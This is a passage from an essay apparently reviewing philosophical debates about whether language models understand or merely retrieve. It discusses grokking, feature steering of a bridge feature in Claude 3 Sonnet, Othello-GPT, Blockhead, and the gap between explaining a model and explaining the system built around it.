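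They cite grokking as a first sign that training can produce more than memorisation. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, seems to make no progress for a long time, and then abruptly starts to solve new ones. Measures of the network's complexity typically fall at the same point, as expected if a short rule has replaced a long list of memorised answers.

Their main example of conceptual understanding is weaker. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature's activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model generated text claiming that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can steer the model. But no ordinary input produces such a value, so the experiment provides less evidence about what the feature does at its usual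 strength. Swapping the feature's activation between prompts about two different bridges would be a better test.

The two pairs of philosophers mostly agree about the evidence. Both deny that training a model to predict the next word determines how it makes the prediction, and both want to use interventions to find out. Beckmann and Queloz add a theory that certain mechanisms amount to understanding, and their conclusion depends on that theory. A critic who thinks that understanding requires conscious experience could accept every experimental result and still reject their conclusion.

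The Othello results are good evidence that at least one language model doesn't work like Block's machine, but neither does a pocket calculator. Showing that a system computes its answers removes Block's reason for denying that it thinks, but whether it thinks depends on what else thinking requires.

### One task and the whole system

A network could compute B1 and B2 for shapes and faces but look up the answers for arrows in a table. Every swap on faces would then succeed, and researchers would have to test arrows to find the table. If the table held the right answer for every pair of arrows, researchers couldn't detect it from the network's behaviour alone.

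Language models probably mix methods in this way. Beckmann and Queloz cite evidence that they memorize passages of text word for word, learn which short sequences of words are common, and use rough rules alongside more sophisticated mechanisms. Othello-GPT appears to change its method near the end of a game, which suggests that a model can switch methods within a single task. Beckmann and Queloz therefore recommend asking which mechanisms a given model uses for a given task, rather than assessing language models as a class.

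A single well-tested mediator refutes the claim that a model only retrieves, because that claim covers everything the model does. The claim that a model thinks instead of retrieving is just as general, so it needs support from many tasks and kinds of input. Finding one memorised answer doesn't show that a model can do nothing else, since people who know their times tables by heart can also multiply. Millière and Buckner make a similar point about errors, which linguists often attribute to limits of memory or attention when a human speaker makes them.

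Most mediators in these experiments act within a single run of a network, whereas Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's complaint about Blockhead concerned a whole life. To answer it, researchers would have to track a conclusion that a model reaches early in a long conversation and check that changing it alters what the model concludes later.

A language model is only one part of the products people use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the model, which assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, from the system around it, which may generate several answers, run other software or pass work between models. They warn that explaining the model may not be enough to explain such a system. A variable could determine the model's first answer but have no effect on the final one if another component checks and replaces that first answer. An intermediate result could also exist only in notes that one model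 writes and another reads, so testing either model's activations alone would not find it.
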